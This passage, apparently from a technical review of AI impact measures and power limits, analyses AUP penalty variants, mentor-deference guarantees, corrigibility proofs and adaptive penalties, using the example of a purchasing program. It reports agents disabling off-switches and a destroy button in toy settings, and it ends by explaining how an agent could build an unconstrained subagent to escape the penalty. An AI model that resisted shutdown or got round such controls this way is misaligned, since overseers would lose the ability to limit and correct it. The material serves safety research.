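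Next, Turner replaced the scaling term. For a goal whose value runs from 0 to 1, he thinks an agent needs far more additional power to go from 0.9 to 0.99 than from 0.5 to 0.9. It might reach 0.9 by being more useful to its designers and taking basic security precautions, but getting to 0.99 probably involves taking power away from people. But the original formula gives a penalty of 0.8λ for going from 0.5 to 0.9 and only 0.1λ for going from 0.9 to 0.99, even though the second increase needs more power. Turner instead divided by V\*(s) − Q\*(s, ∅), which is how much the agent loses by doing nothing for one step and then acting as well as possible. If the agent loses nothing, waiting is already the best action, so it waits.

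Finally, he penalised only increases. A cautious agent often passes up chances to become better at its task, and its designers have no reason to discourage that. The penalty became

$$\lambda\,\frac{\max\big(\mathbb{E}[V^*(s')]-\mathbb{E}[V^*(s'')],\,0\big)}{V^*(s)-Q^*(s,\varnothing)}$$

Here V\* is the most task reward the agent could collect from a given state, s′ is the state after the action, and s″ is the state after doing nothing.

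Suppose V\*(s) is 0.95, Q\*(s, ∅) is 0.90, and an action would leave the agent 0.04 better off than doing nothing. With the agent's own task as the auxiliary goal, the original formula gives a penalty of 0.04λ/0.90, or about 0.044λ. The last version gives 0.04λ/0.05, or 0.8λ, which is 18 times as large.

The new scaling term keeps the penalty from fading, but it doesn't limit the agent to a human level of power. If every value in the example were 1,000 times as large, the gain would be 40 and the loss from waiting would be 50, so the penalty would still be 0.8λ. The formula roughly measures how close an action comes to the best available one. If no immediate reward is at stake, the penalty for the best action is slightly more than λ, whether the agent can place 20 orders a day or 20,000.

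### What the off-switch check tests

Turner tried the last version in the off-switch gridworld from *Conservative Agency*. Under the original formula, an agent without a model of the environment disabled the switch and reached the goal whenever λ was 1 or less. Under the last version, it did so only when λ was 0.125 or less. Designers could therefore use a wider range of weights without the agent resisting correction.

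This is a very small test. As Turner and colleagues explain, an agent on this map can't both leave the switch alone and reach the goal, so the best possible result is a safe agent that achieves nothing. The test therefore can't show whether any value of λ produces an agent that does something useful without gaining power.

The threshold of 0.125 may also have little to do with the switch. If the penalty for each step along the best route is about λ, an agent that must take eight steps to earn a reward of 1 will give up once λ exceeds about 0.125. It would give up at the same λ on a harmless route of the same length. An agent with a long, harmless task could therefore need a lower λ than one with a short, dangerous task.

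When Turner proposed these revisions, other researchers objected to using the agent's own reward. The agent's ability to do its task differs from people's ability to get what they want, and an agent can harm people without getting any better at its task. They also argued that the task reward and the penalty would directly oppose each other. As designers lowered λ, the agent might switch from doing nothing to pursuing its task without restraint, with no useful setting in between.

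Turner defended the underlying idea with an example. A factory owner could ask the manager to make a lot of paperclips this month but forbid him to expand the factory's capacity or upgrade its machines. The manager could still plan ahead and prevent problems. A critic replied that this instruction is clear only because it lists what is forbidden, and that it's much less clear whether the manager becomes "more able" to make paperclips if he repairs a broken machine or finds steel that causes fewer defects. Turner accepted that these were good questions and that critics had given good arguments against his equations.

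The SafeLife results don't help here, because Turner and colleagues didn't use the agent's own reward as the auxiliary goal. Turner agreed that the revised version would do poorly in SafeLife. He had designed it for agents that might seek power over people, and there are no people in that game.

### Power gained and power already held

The program can place 20,000 orders on its first day and would keep that ability if it did nothing, so it receives no penalty for it, whichever scaling term designers choose. Another program might start out able to place only 20 orders, like the buyer, and grow to 20,000. It would end up as powerful as the first, but would receive a penalty of 999λ for its growth if designers divide by the buyer's power.

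A short calculation makes the exemption explicit. Let P_t be the agent's power at step t, and suppose that its power never falls and that doing nothing leaves it unchanged. Before dividing by the scaling term and multiplying by λ, the discounted sum of all penalties is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,(P_{t+1}-P_t)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}\,(P_t-P_0)$$

The left side penalizes the agent once for each gain in power. The right side penalizes it at every later step for whatever power it holds above its starting level, P₀. If γ is 0.9 and the program grows from 20,000 to 22,000 orders, a single penalty of 2,000 has the same discounted total as a penalty of 200 per step forever. Power up to P₀ is never penalized, even if P₀ is a thousand times the mentor's power.

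Using that power may still incur a penalty, depending on the auxiliary goals. Suppose again that the goal is to obtain as many units as possible by midnight. If the program orders at every opportunity, it will finish with 20,000 units. If it skips one opportunity, it can finish with at most 19,999, because it can't make up the missed order. Each order therefore makes a difference of one unit. Each of the buyer's orders would also make a difference of one unit, but she has only 20 opportunities a day.

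If designers divide the penalty by the buyer's power, each order adds a penalty of λ/20. A full day's penalty is then λ at her pace and 1,000λ at the program's, so the penalty reflects the program's greater use of its power. If they divide by the program's own power, each order adds only about λ/20,000, and the program's total for buying 20,000 units in a day is about λ. The buyer would receive the same total for buying 20 units under a penalty scaled to her own power.

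The penalty can disappear if designers choose a different goal, such as one that depends on how many orders the program could place tomorrow. If the program gets 20,000 new opportunities to order every morning and suppliers restock overnight, today's orders don't change tomorrow's number. The program could empty every warehouse in the region each day without incurring a penalty, although workshops might have to close for lack of wire. A penalty can therefore fail to limit the use of a capacity that renews itself, even if designers scale it to the buyer.

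An agent can also use power by doing nothing. Suppose the company had signed exclusive contracts with every supplier before it installed the program. The program can then pressure a workshop by not selling it wire. Turner and colleagues chose their baseline partly so that inaction would never be penalised. Not selling is inaction, so its penalty is zero under both scalings.

Designers could penalize the agent for the difference between its power and the mentor's, instead of for changes in its own. If the program can place 20,000 orders a day and the buyer can place 20, the difference is 999 times the buyer's power, so the penalty would be 999λ at every step. The program could reduce this only by giving up power, for example by closing accounts or cancelling contracts. Doing nothing would no longer avoid a penalty, and an agent with a strong reason to get rid of its abilities might do so in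 harmful ways. A simpler precaution is to install the program with a limit of 20 orders a day, so that the ordinary penalty would apply to any increase above that limit.

### Estimating what the mentor could achieve

Designers have to estimate the buyer's power before they can divide by it. The agent can calculate its own attainable utility by planning as well as possible. But the buyer doesn't always find the best plan, and her record shows only what she achieved for the goals she was pursuing. For example, it may contain no evidence of how much wire she could have bought if she had wanted nothing else.

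One way to estimate the mentor's power is to give the agent's planner her limits. Designers could calculate how much the agent could achieve if it could place only 20 orders a day and use only her suppliers. This requires no model of her mind, but it overestimates her power and so makes the penalty too small, because the planner might find a sequence of 20 orders that she would never think of.

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) offers a more realistic approach, although for a different purpose. It models a person who sometimes follows habits and otherwise tends to choose better actions, but does not always find the best one. In the first phase of the paper's learning algorithm, a robot learns how such a person would act for each of many possible goals. In the second phase, the robot holds this behaviour fixed and learns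 how likely the person is to reach each goal, given the robot's own actions.

To get a scaling term, designers could run the second phase with the agent doing nothing, which would estimate what the buyer could achieve without the agent's help. Heitzig and Potham have not tested this extension of the method. They expect the first phase to converge reliably but are less sure about the second, because the agent's behaviour and the person's chances of success depend on each other.

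Heitzig and Potham's model of imperfect choice can make a large difference to measured power. Suppose the buyer can choose one of 20 actions, each of which leads with certainty to a different goal. A perfect planner would always reach whichever goal she had. With the model's rationality parameter set to 3, she would pick the right action only about 51% of the time. With 100 actions, this would fall to about 17%. Designers who counted her options instead of her chances of success would conclude that she was five times as powerful with 100 actions as with 20.

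Designers must also decide when to measure the buyer's power. Suppose the program has already filled a warehouse with 20,000 units. If the buyer took over now, she could end the day with 20,020 units instead of 20. If designers recalculated her power at every step, they would now divide by 20,020 instead of 20, and the penalty would become about a thousand times smaller. The program's own purchases would loosen the limit on it. Measuring her power once, before the program starts work, prevents this, but the figure will become outdated if her job changes.

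The buyer has no power to achieve some goals, such as holding 1,000 units by midnight, so dividing by her power would mean dividing by zero. The program's power for this goal is already at the maximum of 1, so any further gain wouldn't show up in the measure. Designers can avoid both problems by rewarding each unit separately or by averaging over several goals, but an average might depend heavily on which goals they included.

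The unit of measurement matters just as much. Heitzig and Potham measure power in bits, so each additional bit doubles the effective number of goals a person can reach. Suppose each possible number of units bought in a day is a separate goal. The buyer can reliably choose any number from 0 to 20, which gives her log₂ 21, or about 4.4 bits. The program can choose any number from 0 to 20,000, which gives it about 14.3 bits. The program can buy a thousand times as many units as the buyer, but it has only about 10 more bits of power.

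Growing from 20,000 to 22,000 orders adds 0.14 bits to the program's power. Dividing this by the buyer's 4.4 bits gives a penalty of about 0.03λ, compared with 100λ when counting orders. A change in bits depends on proportional growth, so measuring power in bits works like dividing by the program's own power. Designers who want the buyer's power to set the limit need to keep the original units.

### Measuring people's power directly

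Heitzig and Potham propose measuring what people can achieve and making the agent protect or increase it. Under their approach, a program would be penalized for closing a workshop because the owner would lose options. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) contrasts this focus on people with AUP's focus on the agent.

The agent doesn't need to know what anyone actually wants. A goal is any set of states that a person might wish to bring about, and the agent considers a wide range of them. For each person h and goal g, it estimates C, the discounted probability that the person will reach the goal. It then combines these estimates into a measure of that person's power, I, and combines everyone's power into a total, P:

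$$I_h=\log_2\sum_g (C_h^g)^{\zeta},\qquad P=-\log_2\sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h}$$

Because the exponent ζ is greater than 1, reliable options count for more. With ζ = 2, a person who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit of power. If she can instead choose between two coin tosses, she can reach each of four outcomes with probability at most 1/2. Her power is then log₂(4 × 1/4), or 0 bits, because she can't count on any of them.

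The exponent ξ protects people who have little power. Suppose two workshops can each choose between making cables and making motors, so their owners have 1 bit each. With ξ = 1, the total is 0. The program then buys so much wire that one workshop can only make motors. Its owner's power falls to 0 bits, while the other owner's rises to 10 bits. The total falls to about −0.001. No gain for the second owner, however large, can make up for the first owner's loss of her only bit. With ξ = 2, even gains for three other owners who each started with 1 bit wouldn't be enough.

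Heitzig and Potham derive these formulas from explicit requirements. For example, moving power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one must increase the total, as long as it doesn't reverse their positions. They also require the agent to consider how people's power develops over time. The agent then favours actions that should lead to more human power, but doesn't always choose the one with the highest estimated power, because the formula may leave out something important about power.

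In a 2025 experiment, Heitzig and Potham placed a robot and one simulated human in a gridworld with a locked door. The human wanted to reach a square behind the door but couldn't open it. The robot wasn't given the human's goal, so it treated every open square as a possible goal. It was rewarded for increasing the number of places the human could reach. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way.

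This shows that a robot can learn to be helpful without knowing a person's goal, but the environment had one person and no conflict, so it didn't test whether the method would stop an agent from buying up goods that other people needed. The 2026 paper leaves large-scale estimation and experiments to later work. It also calls for independent attempts to find failures, because errors in the agent's model of people could lead to wishful thinking about how much power those people have.

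The method also doesn't limit the agent's own power. Heitzig and Potham give the example of a robot that does research and shares its findings with people, who can understand only some of them. The robot might gain more power than the people do. Heitzig and Potham consider it debatable whether this is a problem if people are also becoming more powerful. The method would allow the purchasing program to grow to 200,000 orders a day as long as the program's model predicted no loss of human power.

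Making an agent value human power may even give it a reason to resist being switched off for good. Heitzig and Potham analyse a robot that can disable a pause button and a destroy button. Destroying a robot that helps people do more would permanently reduce their power, so for most settings they consider, the robot disables the destroy button. It usually leaves the pause button working, unless it expects people to use the buttons too often or to lose too much while it is paused. The robot might also give people false beliefs about one another if it calculated that they would achieve more as a result.

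Designers could give the agent an ordinary task and use the total of human power only as a constraint. Heitzig and Potham suggest requiring that the total's long-term value never fall, or never drop below its starting level. The purchasing program could then try to keep the shelves full, but only through plans that preserved the power of the buyer, the workshop owners and everyone else in its model. Heitzig and Potham warn, however, that such a plan may not exist. If a copper mine closed and left every workshop with fewer options, human power would fall even if the program did nothing. The constraint would then also need a baseline, so that it counted only the losses the program caused.

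## How could a power bound be added to a mentor guarantee?

Designers could add a power limit to Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent in at least four ways. They could reduce the agent's reward when it gains power, treat crossing the limit as an event that has never happened, make the agent ask its mentor before crossing the limit, or measure the agent's impact relative to the mentor's action rather than to doing nothing.

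No published theorem appears to cover any of these combinations. The results in the table are new derivations from Cohen and Hutter's definitions and proofs, and nobody has peer-reviewed them.

| Way of adding the limit | Avoiding unprecedented events | Earning as much as the mentor | Asking less and less often | Limit on power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract a penalty from reward | Holds after an adjustment | Holds for reward minus the penalty | Holds | A limit per action, under an extra condition |
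| Treat the limit as an unprecedented event | Holds | Holds | Holds | Probable, until the first crossing |
| Ask the mentor at the limit | Holds | Can fail | Can fail | Certain for the agent's own actions |
| Use the mentor's action as the baseline | Holds after the same adjustment | Holds for reward minus the penalty | Holds | A penalty only, which ignores speed unless the baseline includes her pace |

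### Subtracting a penalty from the agent's reward

Cohen and Hutter's proofs need rewards that lie between 0 and 1 and take finitely many values, and true rewards must never fall below some small positive number. Subtracting a penalty can make the reward negative. Designers can avoid this by capping the penalty at some number c and rescaling the result:

$$\tilde r=\frac{r+\lambda\,(c-p)}{1+\lambda c}$$

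Here r is the task reward, p is the penalty after scaling, and λ is the penalty weight. Rounding the score up to a fixed number of decimal places keeps the number of possible scores finite. With λ and c both set to 1, the wire order that netted 0.875 in the earlier example now scores 0.9375, and the exclusive contracts that netted 0.5 score 0.75. The program still chooses the wire order, because rescaling doesn't change which plan is best.

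If a separate program calculates the penalty and the agent sees only the final score, the penalty is part of the environment from the agent's point of view. The precedent theorem requires the true environment to be among the agent's world-models, so running the environment and calculating the penalty must together fit within the models' limits on time and memory. If they do, the proof works as before. The agent still can't rule out a rival world-model in which causing an unprecedented event E makes every later score 0.

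However, the true model must now include the penalty's code, which may lower the model's starting weight. If the agent halves a model's weight for each extra bit and the code takes 1,000 bits, 1 − β has to shrink by a factor of about 10^301 to give the same protection. A long initial period in which only the mentor acts could restore much of that weight.

Designers could avoid this drawback by giving the agent the formula, but that would break the proof. The agent would learn about the task reward as before and apply the formula only when it plans. The proof would fail because the rival model predicts a task reward of 0 after E, and the formula turns that into a positive score. With λ and c equal to 1 and no penalty, the score is 0.5. A safe plan that earned a task reward of 0.1 per step with a penalty of 0.2 per step would score only 0.45, so the agent might cause E instead.

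Setting the score to 0 whenever the task reward is 0 repairs the proof. True task rewards are never 0, so this exception to the formula never applies in practice, but it makes the rival's prediction as bad as the proof requires. The precedent theorem then holds with the same β, c_E and w(μ) as it did without the penalty.

The guarantee of doing as well as the mentor also holds, but only for the score, which is the reward minus λ times the penalty. Suppose that in the program's position the buyer would earn 0.95 per step with a penalty of 0.2. With λ = 1, her score would be 0.75, and the program could match it by earning only 0.76 per step with a penalty of 0.01.

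Even this requires a penalty that depends only on the record, such as one that designers calculate with a fixed simulator. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's most probable world-models come to predict accurately what will happen under the agent's actual behaviour. But attainable utility depends on what would happen if the agent pursued other goals, which it never does. If each world-model estimated attainable utility itself, the estimates could disagree forever, and the proof would no longer work.

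So far, nothing in this construction limits the agent's power. A limit does follow if none of the world-models that the agent considers predicts a task reward of 0 at any point after the agent starts doing nothing. Doing nothing forever has no penalty, so its worst-case value, before rescaling, is at least 0. The first step of a plan counts for 1 − γ of its discounted value, so a plan whose first action has penalty p is worth at most 1 − λ(1 − γ)p. The agent chooses such a plan only if its worst case is at least as good as that of doing nothing. Every action that the agent chooses for itself therefore satisfies

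$$p\;\le\;\frac{1}{\lambda(1-\gamma)}$$

as long as the cap c is higher than this. The condition about doing nothing is demanding when β is close to 1, because the agent then also considers models in which every reward stops at some arbitrary future step.

Suppose γ = 0.99, and designers measure power as the number of orders the program could place tomorrow, divided by the 20 the buyer could place. With λ = 1,000, no single action can raise the program's capacity by more than a tenth of the buyer's, or two orders a day. But the same reasoning permits a plan in which every action adds 0.02 orders a day. The program takes a million actions in 50 days, so over that time the plan would add 20,000 orders a day.

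A weight this high also makes the agent ask for help less often. With λ = 1,000 and c = 1, the task reward takes up only about a thousandth of the range of scores. In the earlier example, the mentor's plan was worth 0.4 more than the agent's, and the agent deferred with probability 0.2. Rescaling reduces the difference to about 0.0004 and the probability to about 0.0002. The long-run guarantees still hold, but the agent learns from the buyer far more slowly. Designers could compensate by making the random number Z close to 0 most of the time.

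### Treating the limit as an unprecedented event

Designers could instead leave the reward unchanged and make sure the precedent theorem covers the event "the program's power exceeds K times the buyer's". All of Cohen and Hutter's results still hold, because only β and perhaps the starting weights change. If the event's rival model starts with a tenth of the true model's weight, 1 − β can be about 0.0001, as in the $1 million example.

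A pessimistic agent that plans as if it will get no reward beyond the power limit has no reason to cross it. Designers who can define the limit could instead block every action that crosses it, but the agent may then still have a reason to get past the limit, and it might find a route that the block doesn't cover.

This works only if the event hasn't happened yet. From its first day, the program can place a thousand times as many orders as the buyer, so for any K below 1,000 it exceeds the limit whatever it does on its first step. Every plan then has a worst case of 0, so the program defers to the buyer, whose first action sets the precedent. The theorem then no longer covers the event. Designers would have to choose a K above 1,000 or install the program with a much lower order limit.

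Power can also grow without any action by the agent. Suppose designers use the company's bank balance as a simple measure of power, and a customer's payment pushes it over the limit. The program's next action, even if it does nothing, is then its first action above the limit. The program therefore defers to the buyer, and any choice she makes ends the protection. To avoid this, designers could borrow AUP's baseline and define the event as "the program takes an action that puts it over the limit when doing nothing would not".

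Money held is easy to check but misses other forms of power. Signing exclusive contracts, for example, may reduce the company's balance while giving the program much more control over the supply of wire. Designers could also limit daily orders, the number of open supplier accounts and available credit. The extra events, in which one of these limits is exceeded, don't add to the probability of failure as long as their rivals have enough weight, because the same condition on the true model's weight covers them all.

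In principle, the theorem could also cover a direct measure of attainable utility. A program that contains the true world-model and can compute its probabilities could calculate what the agent can achieve within a fixed number of steps. The earlier example of planning 459 steps ahead required more than 10^276 sequences. No real computer could check that many, but the number doesn't grow with the length of the record, so the event can still belong to a class such as polynomial time. The planner's code would also reduce the weight the agent gives the rival. If the code added 300 bits where a count of orders added 40, an agent that halves weights for each bit would give the rival about 10^78 times less weight than it would with the count.

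A series of limits would make the protection less fragile. Designers could set ten limits, starting at 40 orders a day and doubling each time to reach 20,480. If the buyer accidentally crossed one, the next would still apply, so one mistake could at most double the program's power. Limits 20 orders apart would allow much less growth after each mistake, but covering the same range would require about a thousand of them.

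The number of limits matters because each rival takes some of the starting weight. Suppose each rival has a tenth of the true model's weight and there are no other models. With ten rivals, the true model starts with half the total weight. With a thousand, it starts with about 1%, so 1 − β has to be about 50 times smaller than with ten.

The theorem could also cover later crossings of the same limit. If the buyer crosses it on step 700,000, the event "someone crosses the limit after step 700,000" still hasn't happened, and that event has its own rival. But specifying one of a million steps takes about 20 bits, so if the agent halves weights for each bit, covering all of these events requires 1 − β to be about a million times smaller.

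### Asking the mentor at the limit

The agent could check its planned action and defer to the buyer whenever that action would take it over the limit. It would then never cross the limit on its own. As long as the check is correct, this holds with certainty, whatever β and the starting weights are.

The precedent theorem still holds unchanged if the mentor acts on more steps. It already excludes steps on which the mentor acts, and Cohen and Hutter's limit on how far the true model's weight can fall holds for any policy.

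The guarantee of earning as much as the mentor can fail, because its proof relies on the agent keeping some chance of carrying out its own plan and learning what happens. Suppose the program calculates that one enormous purchase would be very profitable. It rents extra warehouses every morning to prepare, but every afternoon the check refers the purchase to the buyer, who orders a single unit instead. The program never gets evidence that the purchase would fail, so it keeps renting warehouses, and the company does worse than if the buyer had worked alone.

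The program may also refer far more orders to her than she can review. If the limit is 1,000 orders a day and the program plans to place 20,000, it refers 19,000 to her every day. If she can review 20 a day, she would need 950 days to get through one day's referrals.

Designers could remove actions above the limit from the program's planning, so that it no longer prepares for purchases it can't make. The program still might not ask less and less often. Suppose the buyer's policy is worth 0.9 because she sometimes makes a purchase above the limit, while the program's best plan below the limit is worth 0.7. If Z is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2, the program defers on about 10% of steps, or 2,000 questions a day, for as long as this difference lasts.

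The program could default to doing nothing when the mentor is too busy to answer, but the precedent theorem wouldn't cover those steps, because it covers only actions from the agent's pessimistic plan. Doing nothing can also cause an unprecedented event, for example by letting the company's insurance lapse.

A single question about the whole day's plan would be quicker for the buyer to answer and would show her the total. But she would be inspecting a plan instead of choosing an action, which is the kind of oversight Cohen and Hutter warn about. The plan would also be much larger than any in her record.

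### Using the mentor's action as the baseline

AUP usually compares an action with doing nothing. Designers could compare it with what the mentor would do in the same position:

$$\text{Penalty}^{m}(h,a)=\sum_i\left|Q_i(h,a)-\sum_{a'}\pi^m(a'\mid h)\,Q_i(h,a')\right|$$

The inner sum is the average attainable utility after the mentor's possible actions. In the example with wire and cash, suppose the buyer would certainly order one unit. The penalty before scaling is then 0 for ordering one unit, 0.02 for doing nothing, and 0.38 for signing exclusive contracts. This baseline would suit tasks such as driving, where doing nothing can be dangerous.

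But it brings back the problem of speed. If the buyer would place an order at each of the program's 20,000 daily opportunities, the program can place all 20,000 orders without a penalty. To limit the total, the baseline must include her pace, for example 20 orders a day and no action at the other 19,980 opportunities. If the auxiliary goal is to obtain as many units as possible by midnight and designers divide the penalty by the buyer's power, each order beyond the 20 adds a penalty of λ/20. A day at the program's full speed then has a total penalty of 999λ, while a day at her pace has none.

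The agent doesn't know the buyer's policy, so it has to estimate the baseline from its mentor-models. If the record shows who chose each action, the estimate depends only on the record, and the argument for subtracting a penalty from reward applies again. With the exception for task rewards of 0 in place, the precedent theorem holds even if the estimate is wrong. After the penalty is subtracted, the agent also still earns at least as much as the mentor, but this comparison may mean very little if the estimate is wrong.

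When the mentor's choice is uncertain, the penalty can also fail to distinguish the agent's behavior from the mentor's. In Cohen and Hutter's example, the mentor flips a fair coin. If an auxiliary goal is worth 1 after heads and 0 after tails, its average value is 0.5, so heads and tails both have a penalty of 0.5. An agent that always chooses heads then has the same penalty as the mentor.

This is a serious weakness for the purchasing program. Suppose it gives equal weight to two hypotheses, that the buyer would stop before cornering the market and that she would keep buying. Stopping and buying then have the same penalty, so the penalty gives the program no reason to stop. And if the program learns that she would sign exclusive contracts, the penalty is 0.4 for doing nothing and zero for signing.

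### Ranking safety above the task

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) combines deference to a human with a version of AUP. In the simplest setting, an assistant can bypass its off-switch by acting immediately, shut itself down, or propose an action and wait for the human to either let it act or switch it off. The human and the assistant may each see only part of the situation.

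The assistant maximises a weighted sum of five utilities:

| Utility | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | α₁ | 1 for waiting, −1 for acting immediately or shutting itself down |
| Switch access | α₂ | Minus the change in the probability that the off-switch works |
| Truthfulness | α₃ | 1 if every message is true, −1 otherwise |
| Low impact | α₄ | Minus the AUP penalty |
| Task | α₅ | Ordinary task reward, between −B and B |

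The AUP penalty averages over k auxiliary utilities, each between 0 and 1:

$$\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left|\mathbb{E}_{b}[u_i]-\mathbb{E}_{b'}[u_i]\right|$$

Here b is the assistant's belief about the state of the world before the round's actions, and b′ is its belief afterwards. The baseline is an imaginary action that leaves the world unchanged. The formula doesn't divide by the assistant's power or the human's, so it doesn't compare what each can do.

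The weights decrease from α₁ to α₅ and must also satisfy

$$\alpha_1>\alpha_3+\tfrac12\alpha_4+B\alpha_5,\qquad \alpha_3>\tfrac12\alpha_4+B\alpha_5,\qquad \alpha_4>\frac{2B}{|c_{\min}|}\,\alpha_5$$

The proof requires |c_min| to be the smallest nonzero penalty. If B is 1 and the smallest nonzero penalty is 0.1, the weights 34, 23, 22, 21 and 1 meet all the conditions. A penalty of 0.1 then lowers the weighted total by 2.1, while the largest possible improvement in the task, from −1 to 1, raises it by only 2.

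Theorem 1 shows that, under these conditions, every optimal assistant waits for the human, preserves the off-switch, tells the truth and incurs no AUP penalty. It maximises task reward only within those limits. Nayebi's guarantee is stronger than a penalty with a small weight could give, but the assistant has to ask about every action, so a purchasing program of this kind would need 20,000 approvals a day.

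The proof also assumes that the assistant can always find a truthful message that leads to no penalty. That may be impossible if the auxiliary utilities include anything the task affects. For example, if one measures the company's stock of wire, every order changes it, and the weights make even the smallest change worse than not doing the task. Designers would have to choose auxiliary utilities that ordinary orders don't affect, or exempt small changes from the penalty.

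Nayebi also allows for errors in learning and planning. Under Theorem 2, the probability that the assistant acts without approval, lies or has an AUP penalty is at most a constant times the total error. With the weights above, the constant is about 11, so a total error of 0.001 gives a limit of about 1.1%.

The version for many steps, Theorem 3, is much weaker. If the rewards aren't clipped, it requires the discount factor to be below 1/3 even if every nonzero penalty has the maximum size of 1. If the smallest penalty is 0.1, the discount factor must be below about 0.048, so a reward on the next step counts for less than a twentieth as much as the same reward now. The effect of errors also grows quickly. With a discount factor of 0.3, the bound for 20 steps multiplies errors by about 12 billion.

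Theorem 3 also includes a "control meter", which measures how much control humans have lost on a scale from 0 to 1. Designers assign each action a risk of raising the meter. If the assistant avoids all the failures above, the probability that the meter ever exceeds a level x within T steps is at most exp(−x²/(2T)). Over 100 steps, this bound is very weak, since it allows up to a 99.6% chance that the meter exceeds 0.9.

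Another part of the theorem concerns whether people benefit overall. Its bound is informative only if expected task utility is at least B in every situation without a failure. Since task utility can't exceed B, that would require the best possible result every time, with no errors.

Nayebi then considers how to check an agent after an attacker has changed it, and proves that no program can decide for every agent and environment whether a violation will ever occur. Nayebi instead proposes simulating a limited number of steps many times. The check passes an agent if the estimated frequency of violations is below one quarter, so it would usually pass an agent with a 10% chance of a violation.

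### Adjusting the penalty after each violation

Overman and Bayati don't require designers to find the right penalty weight in advance. Their agent maximises utility minus λ times the overseers' penalty for departing from the baseline action. After each step, the method updates λ:

$$\lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_t+\eta\,(\ell_t-\alpha)$$

Here ℓ is the loss on that step (for example, 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise), α is the target rate, and η controls the size of the adjustment. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.1, a violation raises λ by 0.095 and a safe step lowers it by 0.005, so 19 safe steps cancel one violation.

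Overman and Bayati leave out AUP's scaling term because the method adjusts λ anyway. The limit therefore depends on the violations the system records rather than on the agent's or a mentor's power. If the purchasing program became ten times as powerful without a recorded violation, λ would keep falling.

Besides a safe baseline action, the guarantee requires finitely many states and actions and a positive penalty for every other action. Above some threshold λ̄, the agent then always chooses the baseline action. The losses stop, so λ can't rise much further. Since λ goes up with each violation, a limit on λ is also a limit on the number of violations:

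$$\ell_0+\ell_1+\dots+\ell_{n-1}\;\le\;\alpha n+\frac{\bar\lambda-\lambda_0}{\eta}+1$$

Here n is the number of steps and λ₀ is the starting value of λ. The limit holds for any sequence of situations, even one that an adversary chooses, but it can take many steps to become useful. With λ̄ = 1, λ₀ = 0 and η = 0.1, the limit would allow 11 more violations than the target rate does, which over 100 steps is 11 percentage points above the target.

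The actual violation rates in the MACHIAVELLI games were much closer to their targets. Overman and Bayati ran each setting ten times for 100 steps. In the first game, always choosing the least harmful action earned a reward of 35.0. With a 15% target, the violation rate was 12.7%, and the reward was 55.5, about the same as the reward without a penalty.

In the second game, the penalty reduced the player's earnings more. The player earned 435 without the penalty, 343 with a 15% target and 316 with a 5% target, while always choosing the least harmful action earned 250. The violation rate was 12.0% with the 15% target and 6.1% with the 5% target. Separate calls to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the same model as the player, judged which actions were violations, so these rates depend on how well the model recognised them.

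Violations can also take time to become visible. Overman and Bayati prove that if the system learns of each loss at most D steps late, the limit on total losses rises by D. Suppose the effects of cornering a market become visible after 20 working days. The purchasing program takes 400,000 steps in that time, so even after a year of five million steps, the delay adds 8 percentage points to the limit on the average rate.

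A limit on the average rate doesn't protect against a single irreversible loss. If the program's only violation in a million steps is bankrupting the company, its rate is one in a million, far below a 5% target. Setting the target to 0 isn't enough either, because in the example with λ̄ = 1, the bound would still allow up to 11 violations in total.

A target of 0 would prevent every violation if λ started high enough. Overman and Bayati prove that a starting value of B/κ is enough, where B is now the largest advantage in utility that any action has over the baseline, and κ is the smallest penalty for any harmful action. If B is 1 and κ is 0.01, this value is 100. But designers would need to know in advance how strongly the overseers react to every harmful action, including those nobody has thought of.

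With a target above 0, the agent also becomes less cautious during a long period without violations. If λ starts at 0, with a 5% target and η = 0.1, a thousand safe steps would lower it to −5, which would reward the agent for departing from the baseline. In their experiment with a coding agent, Overman and Bayati prevent λ from falling below 0. But when λ is 0, there is no penalty for departing from the baseline, so an agent that had caused no violations for years could take its first catastrophic action without being penalized.

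## How could an agent gain power without paying the penalty?

An AUP penalty depends on what the agent itself could achieve, so an agent can avoid it by getting something else to act in its place. Suppose the auxiliary goal is to obtain as many units as possible in a day, and the purchasing program writes a second program that can place 200,000 orders a day. The second program takes no instructions from the first, but it always leaves 20,000 units on the market in case the first starts buying. The first program can still obtain 20,000 units a day, as it could before, so its penalty is zero. Dividing the penalty by the buyer's power still gives zero.

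### Building a second agent

In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, Armstrong (2020) calls the second agent a subagent. In his main example, a robot on a grid earns a reward of 1 the first time any robot steps on a blue button. The auxiliary goal is to reach a red button eight moves away, so the robot's attainable utility for that goal is γ^8, where γ is the discount factor. The robot can assemble three parts next to it into another robot.

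Under the simple AUP formula, which compares each action with one step of doing nothing, the robot can build the subagent from the parts without a penalty, because it stays eight moves from the red button, just as it would if it did nothing. It programs the subagent to wait for two turns and then carry out any plan the robot chooses. Switching the subagent on has no penalty either, because the robot could still walk straight to the red button before the subagent could interfere. The robot then does nothing, which the formula never penalises, while the subagent acts without any limit.

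Turner and colleagues' main agent looks further ahead by assuming that it will do nothing for several steps after each action. This blocks the trick, because the robot really does do nothing once it has built the subagent, so the subagent can't behave one way in the imagined future and another in the real one. But the penalty then works much like a comparison with a world in which the robot never acted, and Armstrong finds a way around that too.

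In that version, a penalty on gains in power applies whenever the robot comes within eight moves of the red button. The direct route to the blue button passes too close, so the robot has to take a winding corridor, which takes 28 moves. A subagent could take the direct route in 9 moves without triggering the penalty, because the robot itself would still be eight moves from the red button. If the subagent takes 5 turns to build and γ is 0.99, pressing the blue button is worth about 0.87 with the subagent and 0.75 without it.

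To avoid the penalty, the robot has to give up some control. If a subagent beside the red button would obey when the robot shouted "go south", the robot's attainable utility would rise and the penalty would apply. The penalty would also apply if the subagent were going to press the button itself, because the robot could then achieve the auxiliary goal by waiting. So the penalty still discourages the pair from pressing the red button, but it no longer limits their ability to press it.

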